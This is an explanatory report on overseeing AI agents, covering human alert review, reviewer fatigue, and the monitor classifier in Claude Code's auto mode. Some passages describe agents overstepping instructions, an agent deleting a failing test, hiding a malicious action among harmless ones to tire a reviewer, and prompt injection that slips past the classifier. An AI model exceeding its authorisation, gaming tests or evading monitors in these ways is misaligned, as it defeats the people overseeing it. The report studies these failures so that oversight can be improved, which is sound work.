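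The insurer needs seeded tests to measure how often the monitor catches rare problems. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 known bad transcripts, its catch rate for that kind of problem is probably between 79% and 96%. Someone who didn't write the monitor's instructions should design the tests. Otherwise, the tests will cover only the tricks the instructions already mention. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, because nearly all of the insurer's transcripts are harmless and the insurer can count the alerts from an ordinary day.

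After each incident, the insurer should find out where the system failed. The transcript may never have reached the monitor, as at TD, or the monitor may have scored it too low. If the monitor flagged it but a reviewer closed the alert, changing the threshold won't help. FINRA expects firms to keep looking for loopholes and to state in writing what extra reviews they will do when they find one. Raymond James's settlement required it to search its old emails for violations it might have missed.

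The insurer should then add the bad transcript and several variations on it to a permanent test set, and run the monitor on that set before any change takes effect, including changes meant only to reduce false alarms. If Raymond James had kept a few emails about borrowing from customers and run its lexicon on them each time it removed a keyword, it would have seen that the lexicon flagged none of them.

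## Velocity Clearing and alerts that nobody investigated

Even a well-chosen alert is useless if nobody investigates it. Velocity Clearing, a brokerage firm in New Jersey, had software that flagged possible market manipulation by its customers. According to FINRA, which fined the firm $1 million in September 2025, staff closed more than 147,000 of these alerts without investigating them. Velocity then installed a new system, which raised about 15.2 million alerts. Staff kept closing alerts without investigation, and in early 2025 more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

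Many of the alerts were for spoofing or for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a security look more actively traded than it is. Velocity's written procedures didn't cover how to judge an alert, how to record the decision, when to pass the alert to a principal, or whether it mattered that one customer had set off a large number of them. Compliance staff had no training in reviewing alerts, and nobody checked the ones they closed.

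The old software could also detect prearranged trading, in which both sides secretly agree on a trade beforehand, but Velocity left that feature off. It stayed off even after other brokerage firms asked about more than 40 of Velocity's customers. When Velocity turned it on, the feature raised more than 10,000 alerts in two months, and nobody reviewed any of them.

FINRA blamed a combination of high alert volume, short staffing and lack of training. Great Point's staff misjudged all 130 flagged emails, few enough that the main problem must have been training or diligence. At Velocity, even excellent reviewers could not have kept up with the alerts.

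### How many people Velocity would have needed

FINRA doesn't say when the new system started. If it had been running for 400 working days, or about 19 months, it raised an average of 38,000 alerts a day. Reading them at one minute each would have taken 633 hours a day, which would require about 80 people reading for eight hours without a break, or about 106 people reading for six hours, as assumed for the insurer. One person would have needed nearly 58 years to clear the backlog alone.

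A minute is also very little time for an investigation. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating cyberattacks, found that human analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity security alert. At that pace, Velocity would have needed between 1,050 and 2,100 people. Most trading alerts are probably simpler, but hiring clearly wasn't a realistic answer. Even corporate security teams, which are used to large volumes, typically receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, although some reports give figures above 10,000.

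The size of a backlog can also be a misleading measure of how much work people have done. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. Velocity's would have been about 34%. But closing an alert counts as a decision, so the firm could have cut the rate to zero by closing the remaining alerts without examining them. A company should count an alert as investigated only if the reviewer recorded what they examined.

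### Why the queue kept growing

Suppose the insurer's monitor raises 250 alerts a day and its six reviewers can read 216. The backlog grows by 34 a day, to 680 after 20 working days and 8,500 after 250. It will keep growing until the insurer gets fewer alerts or more reading time. By Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, the average wait is the backlog divided by the number of alerts cleared per day. After 250 days, a new alert would wait about 39 working days for a reviewer.

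Limiting each reviewer's workload doesn't solve this. The limit protects their attention, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in a proposal for reviewing AI output, but the backlog still grows if work arrives faster than they can review it. If the insurer doubled its agents and its alerts also doubled, the same six people could read only half as large a share of the alerts.

Alerts also have to wait when there are enough reviewers, because they don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait:

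wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

Here *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of alerts each can handle per hour, *λ* is the number that arrive per hour, and *P* is the chance that a new alert finds every reviewer busy. The insurer's six reviewers can each handle six alerts an hour, so *cμ* is 36. As *λ* approaches 36, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait becomes very long.

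| Alerts in a six-hour day | Share of reviewers' time used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 67% | 1.4 minutes |
| 180 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 204 | 94% | 26 minutes |
| 210 | 97% | 55 minutes |
| 216 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently. In practice, a fault shared by many agents would produce a burst of alerts, so the waits would be longer.

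The threshold that produced 204 alerts a day looked best for the insurer's monitor because it nearly filled the reviewers' time. But an average wait of 26 minutes is too long for reviewers to interrupt a fifteen-minute task. The insurer would have to leave some of its reviewers' time unused or have them review urgent alerts first.

*SARC* recommends that the system refuse an action if the wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. The insurer could apply this rule to payments that need approval. When reviewers are busy, this would delay some legitimate payments but wouldn't let fraudulent ones through unchecked.

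AI could help reviewers get through alerts faster, for instance by summarising each transcript. But *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that such help can stabilise an overloaded queue only if it reduces the total human attention each task needs, including later corrections. Suppose summaries cut the insurer's reading time from ten minutes to six, but one alert in four comes back because the summary left something out, and then takes another 20 minutes. Each alert now takes 11 minutes on average, so the queue grows faster than before.

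### Long sessions of review

An overloaded reviewer may also miss problems in the alerts they do read, possibly because attention fades over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and spot when it jumped two positions instead of one. They got worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts.

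Hundreds of laboratory studies followed, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four in real workplaces, with mixed results. They ran a much larger one, using data from 360 experts who read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. Over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts detected as many cancers at the end as at the beginning.

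They also raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session but 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases at the end don't explain this, because in part of the study two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern. An earlier Norwegian study, however, found that experts detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases.

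This is good evidence against assuming that every reviewer needs a break after half an hour. It doesn't show that people can read transcripts all day, since mammograms are images and half the cases took 36 seconds or less. The experts also controlled their pace, which may have been important. A reviewer who watches agents' actions scroll past live is more like one of Mackworth's observers, so the insurer should let its reviewers open each transcript when they are ready.

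### Why people miss rare problems

There is stronger evidence that people miss things because they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was a test. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one sitting and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers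 missed in normal practice.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The lack of consequences would more likely make them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement, though an unusual task may have held their attention better.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished between sensitivity, which is a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity barely changed, but people wanted much more evidence. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. This may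 be an overestimate, because smaller studies found bigger shifts, a common sign that journals have published mainly the striking results. Professionals showed much the same effect as novices.

Mind wandering may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

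Most of this research uses images, although experiments with people handling emails have found a similar effect. If it also applies to transcripts, a monitor with better precision would reduce the time reviewers waste on false alarms and make them more likely to recognise real problems. The insurer also couldn't measure its reviewers' catch rate in a training session where half the transcripts are bad. If Evans and colleagues had relied on their second test, they would have put the radiologists' catch rate at 88% instead of 70%.

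Adding a second reader doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when individuals missed more than half the targets. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of recognising a bad transcript, independently of one another. A majority vote would catch it only 35% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. If any one of them could escalate it, they would catch it 78% of the time but would also raise more false alarms.

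Seeded tests can reduce the effect as well as measure it. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans, tell screeners when they have found one, and retrain those who miss too many. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a similar method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), with students who searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. When the researchers scattered 50 extra searches among these, each containing a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with almost no increase in false alarms.

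But the benefit mostly applied to targets that resembled the planted ones. If all of the insurer's seeded tests involved fraudulent payments, reviewers might get better at spotting those but not leaked customer data. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. So the insurer should tell reviewers which planted transcripts they caught or missed, but not congratulate them each time they correctly close a harmless one.

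### Repeated alerts in hospitals

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more frequent. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied it among 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million software reminders to do things like give a vaccine or order a test.

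Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per appointment. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance.

The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference to how often they accepted reminders, and their acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't gradually fall. This suggests that the problem was the number of uninformative reminders competing for attention in each appointment, more than workload or boredom. However, the researchers compared clinicians who already received different numbers of reminders, so other differences between the clinicians or their patients may explain part of the result. They also measured whether clinicians accepted a reminder,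 not whether they should have, and ignoring a repeated reminder is sometimes correct.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a similar pattern among nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The evidence on vigilance is the nurses' own assessment.

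### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people get worse as alerts pile up, sending them more could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation of one person approving a coding agent's actions. The idea of a tiring reviewer came from earlier work, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), but Turan applied it to agents. The chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

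*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. By the 50th action the chance has dropped to 50%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A monitor combining fixed rules with an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically. A dangerous action could get through because the monitor scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest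 dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions was safer than sending all of them, even though the other 45 went ahead with no human check. The best threshold still let through 42% of the dangerous actions, so in this simulation a larger capacity helped far more than a better threshold.

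An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a monitor that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the monitor sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

These results come from a simulation, and the finding that more review can be less safe follows largely from a fatigue curve that Turan chose without fitting it to real people. The curve is much steeper than the breast-screening evidence suggests. Those experts detected cancers just as well after 200 cases, while Turan's simulated reviewer misses four in five dangerous actions after 65. The model also overestimates fresh reviewers, since real ones miss some dangerous actions even before they tire.

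The labels are also uncertain. Turan assigned them, and when three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. Their majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time, so some of the "dangerous" actions that got through might have been acceptable to another reviewer.

Turan calls for a study that measures the curve in real reviewers. The study would need to plant known bad actions at random points in their queues and record how many they catch at each stage of the day. It should assign workloads at random, because reviewers who choose to read more may be better at the job. It should also record false alarms, to show whether tired reviewers lose the ability to recognise a bad action or just want more evidence before reporting it. It would also be useful to measure how much reviewers recover after a break.

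Such a study would be slow if bad actions were planted at a realistic rate. To estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points in each quarter of the day, the researchers would need roughly 96 planted actions per quarter, or 384 in total. If 1% of the items were planted, the insurer's six reviewers would take about 178 working days to read enough items. At 5% they would need only 36 days, but seeing bad actions more often would probably make them more alert than usual.

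### Limiting the load and checking the reviewers

A limit on alerts makes sense without Turan's curve, because even a tireless reviewer has limited time, and each pointless alert takes time from real ones. The insurer could limit each reviewer to 30 alerts a day, or 180 for the team. Urgent alerts would then wait about six minutes on average, and the remaining 36 readings could go to random review and seeded tests, which can wait for a quiet moment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue.

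The insurer needs to decide in advance what it will do when alerts exceed the limit. It could raise the monitor's threshold for low-risk work and record which alerts it left unread, or it could slow the agents down. An insurer can usually hold back a batch of claims for an hour, whereas Velocity would have lost business by restricting its customers' trading. If alerts exceed the limit every day, the insurer has too many agents for its reviewers or a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

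Grouping related alerts can reduce the load much further. Suppose Velocity's 38,000 daily alerts had come from 200 customers. Putting all of each customer's alerts into one case would have left 200 cases a day to review. At 20 minutes a case, 11 people could have handled them, and they would also have seen patterns that aren't visible in single alerts. Another brokerage firm, SpeedRoute, resolved its alerts one at a time for four years, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations*. It never checked whether the same two traders kept trading with each other, which could have been a sign of prearranged trades.

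It is natural to group alerts about the same kind of action by agents with the same instructions. But a reviewer can then miss one serious case among hundreds of similar harmless ones. If they read five random transcripts from a group of 300, they have a 98% chance of missing any particular one. They should also read the highest-scoring transcript in the group, and software should keep any alert about a large payment separate.

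Supervisors also need to watch the reviewers. Reid and colleagues warn that overload can go unnoticed long before it leads to a visible failure. The speed at which reviewers close alerts is a useful sign. If Velocity closed 10 million alerts in 400 working days, ten people working eight hours a day would have had under 12 seconds for each. But speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the breast-screening experts became faster without missing more cancers. When a reviewer suddenly speeds up, a supervisor should reread some of the alerts they closed before judging their work.

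The share of alerts that a reviewer closes as harmless is harder to interpret, because most alerts are harmless. If 2% are real, a perfect reviewer who reads 30 a day has about a 55% chance of finding nothing on a given day. The chance of finding nothing in two weeks, after 300 alerts, is only 0.2%. A reviewer who has closed everything for that long is probably missing problems, unless the monitor's precision has dropped. Seeded tests can show which explanation is correct.

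## Programmers supervising coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent usually also supervises it, deciding whether it may run a risky command and whether its finished code is good enough to use. The programmer faces far fewer decisions than Velocity's staff did, but the agent's requests interrupt other work, and the programmer wants the task finished.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these constant prompts. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, but a sandbox takes effort to maintain, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. They could also turn off the prompts, but that removed the protection too.

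According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the people using the command-line version of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is much the same as letting it run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

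The prompts were also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

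Many programmers say they don't always read coding agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

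Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with permission requests than other developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

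Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how much the developers used agents. Training developers on the dangers of agents may therefore do little about approval fatigue.

### The check that replaced the prompts

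On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, software decides which actions to allow. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits and undo them with version control. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to a classifier, an AI model that monitors the agent and allows or blocks each action without waiting for a reviewer.

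The system works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning through the case before deciding. When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

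The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing to the classifier that the user implicitly approved something, and it keeps malicious text on a web page from reaching the classifier. Anthropic found that including the reasoning and tool results made the classifier worse at spotting agents that overstepped.

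When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This saves a lot of human attention. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's agents write code and each sends 200 actions a day to a similar classifier. A 0.4% false alarm rate would produce about 1,600 false blocks a day. If each block raised an alert, the six reviewers would receive more than seven times as many as they can read, but with this design most would only require the agent to try again.

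Retries also give a determined agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three dangerous actions would get at least one through 43% of the time. The limit of three blocks in a row helps, but it can't stop an agent that succeeds before reaching it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history.

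### What 1,053 testers caught

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

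The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer every prompt.

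The testers caught six, or 5%, of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. A company therefore can't multiply the two miss rates to work out how safe it would be with both checks.

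The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is closer to the one Turan assumed than to the breast-screening results. Limiting the number of prompts would help, but not nearly enough, because the testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early on.

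Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the difference existed before they had seen any prompts.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they didn't own the code and a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Someone whose company could lose its customer database might read the prompt more closely. But programmers at work also know their projects well and may feel safe approving requests quickly.

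Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when agents work for longer without stopping. It hasn't published the testers' false alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many harmless commands they would have rejected. Even so, people probably wouldn't have matched the classifier, because the gap is very large. But 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often an experienced engineer would notice a dangerous command on a system they run.

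A smaller experiment shows how much the setting matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of these, compared with 54% in a group where a model reviewed the actions.

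Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Bad actions made up more than a third of what they saw, the session was short, and the prompts described consequences that anyone could understand. The study can't separate these effects, but it shows that people given the right kind of prompt can catch far more than one in seven bad actions.

### Which questions to ask people

Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

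Approving 97% of commands isn't necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they've spotted a danger, but they can't have rejected two plans in five without paying some attention to them. A plan appears less often than a permission prompt, describes the work in ordinary language, and comes when changing course takes little effort.

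When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had interrupted agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

This suggests dividing the work between software, which can check whether a command is destructive, and the user, who can say whether they wanted that result. In the force-push case, the classifier had already identified the command as dangerous. The user only needed to be asked whether they meant to overwrite the code's history, which they could have answered in seconds. A good prompt would state the effect ("This will permanently replace your colleagues' last 12 changes") and leave the command itself as a detail.

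The insurer's six reviewers couldn't answer that question because they didn't give the agent its task. The question should go to the employee who did. But that employee may also be in a hurry to finish, so the insurer could require a reviewer's agreement as well when the effect is severe and irreversible.

To test whether it is better to settle such questions in advance, Yan had a third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow it, never allow it, or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as they came up. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, and had approved 133 of the 148 that got through. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the study wasn't designed to test that explanation.

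An agent may not follow the plan its user approved. A monitor could compare each action with the plan and ask the user again when the agent departs from it. Among developers who had interrupted agents for changing too much, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it left the original plan.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in each mode. A model graded the severity of any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

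These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.048% of automatic ones, a much smaller difference. Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode to work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work in which a mistake is disastrous. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is stronger evidence.

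### Ambiguous instructions

The classifier did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about running and maintaining software. Each request made clear what the user wanted but left something important open, such as which systems the agent could touch or how much damage a mistake might do. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged whether the user had authorised each one.

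Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. The miss rate was highest, at 93%, in tasks where agents had to clean up leftover files and records. In those tasks, agents often edited the underlying files directly if the usual command wasn't available.

Even among the 160 actions the classifier did see, it blocked about 30% of the bad ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so its decisions on these cases were no better than chance.

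The results of the various tests differ mainly because the cases do:

| Test | Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases | 52 in which an agent overstepped | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ambiguous requests | 81% | Not in the published summary |
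| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | Ambiguous requests | 70% | 32% |

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Since their test in April 2026, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. This cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks designed by the AI safety company Apollo Research. Those attacks were malicious by design, though, so the improvement may not extend to an honest agent with a vague request.

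A company's miss rate will depend on its mix of obvious and ambiguous cases. If 90% of the dangerous actions at the insurer were obvious and 10% ambiguous, a classifier with these catch rates would stop about 82% of them. If half were ambiguous, it would stop only 54%. Clearer instructions could therefore improve safety as much as a better classifier. The insurer could also send edits of sensitive files, such as those that control live systems, to the classifier even when the files are inside the project folder.

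Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions. A user might do well because they know what they meant, but a reviewer with only the ambiguous request would have much the same difficulty as the classifier.

Agents also face deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will obey them. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without any permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Because the test used only 72 different attacks, the success rate for new ones could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three.

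In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode's classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve requests, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. Willison gives the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command would look like normal preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

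### Reviewing finished code

Programmers can also wait until the agent has finished and check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two, it had a hidden defect that those tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

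Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). They did more than run the required tests in 65 of those attempts, but they often checked the wrong thing.

In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. To find the bug, a participant had to test a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it.

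In 23 attempts, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked that evidence in five cases, noticed the problem but failed to fix it in four, and fixed the defect in the other 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. A company shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the code is fine, but it could ask which requirements the reviewer tested and how.

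Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so slower reading can't explain the whole difference. But each task involved a single function, and the insurer allows only ten minutes for a whole transcript.

Earlier calculations assumed that the insurer's reviewers would recognise 75% of bad transcripts. If they recognised only 39%, their first-day chance of finding a daily fault shared by 500 agents would fall from about 80% to 57%.

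Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came immediately after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When they completed a correct task in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so this may not hold up in a larger study. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check more often.

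The study used simple tasks and a controlled agent, and the results varied greatly by defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were wrong, so participants had far more reason for suspicion than someone whose agent is nearly always right. The low-prevalence effect would probably make real reviewers do worse, though experienced programmers working on code they know might do better.

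### Why developers rarely watch agents live

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and most used them daily. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at its logs mainly skimmed them.

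Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When something went wrong partway through, correcting the agent often didn't work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Some developers suspected trouble when a task took unusually long, which software could detect just as easily.

Surveys suggest that live supervision is more common. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of the developers they surveyed said they watched their agents' output and intervened when necessary. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of their respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Both surveys took place about a year after the interviews, and habits may have changed. But people who only glanced at a screen and occasionally stopped an agent could also have answered yes, so the surveys don't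 show that people follow the work closely.

The developers interviewed also took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This fails when the tests miss the defect, as they did for the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, or when the agent has deleted an inconvenient test, as in Zhang's example. Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, and said that every line had "looked legit."

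Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 had experience with agents. The interviews are evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are. Still, the developers had practical reasons for them. Wu and colleagues found that 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line was too slow to keep up with agents' output.

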